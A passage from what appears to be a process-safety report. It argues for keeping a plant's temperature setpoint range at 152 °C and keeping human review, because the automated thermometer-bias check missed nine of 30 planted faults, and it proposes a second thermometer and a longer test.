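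On money alone, the company should widen the range. The holds would cost about $132,000 a year, while a badly biased thermometer would cost at most $40,000 a year by the previous section's estimate. The log also meets the first two conditions, although the gain was a quarter smaller than predicted.

The third condition fails by a wide margin. The software raises an alarm only when the heat balance and the thermometer differ by more than 3.16 °C, so it missed nine of the 30 planted biases. Reviewers did better because they ask for a reference reading whenever the heat balance is more than 1.3 °C above the thermometer. Widening the range would remove the reviewers, who are responsible for the perfect score in the log. It would also leave the estimated risk of death at ten times the company's limit, because a check that misses 30% of faults gets no credit in layers of protection analysis.

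The range should therefore stay at 152 °C. A compromise of 153 °C would fail too, because a 5 °C error would then be harmful and the software catches only 88% of 5 °C errors. But the missed biases don't require a narrower range, since at 152 °C a 4 °C error leaves the true temperature at or below 157 °C.

A second thermometer as precise as the first would let the software use a limit of 2.1 °C. If the two instruments' errors are independent, the software would then catch a 4 °C bias more than 99% of the time and have about a 90% chance of passing the 30-case test. Until then, the software could adopt the reviewers' limit of 1.3 °C and hold only the requests that exceed it, about eight a month instead of 40. It would then catch about 96% of 4 °C biases. Proving that the catch rate is above 90% would take a longer test, such as 200 planted cases with no more than 12 misses. The test would have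 to be spread over several months because the heat balance's constant error affects every case in the same way.

If the software passes either test, the wider range should apply first to the feeds in the log. The 35 approved changes covered four of the plant's six feeds, and setpoints above 152 °C for the other two still need a person's approval.
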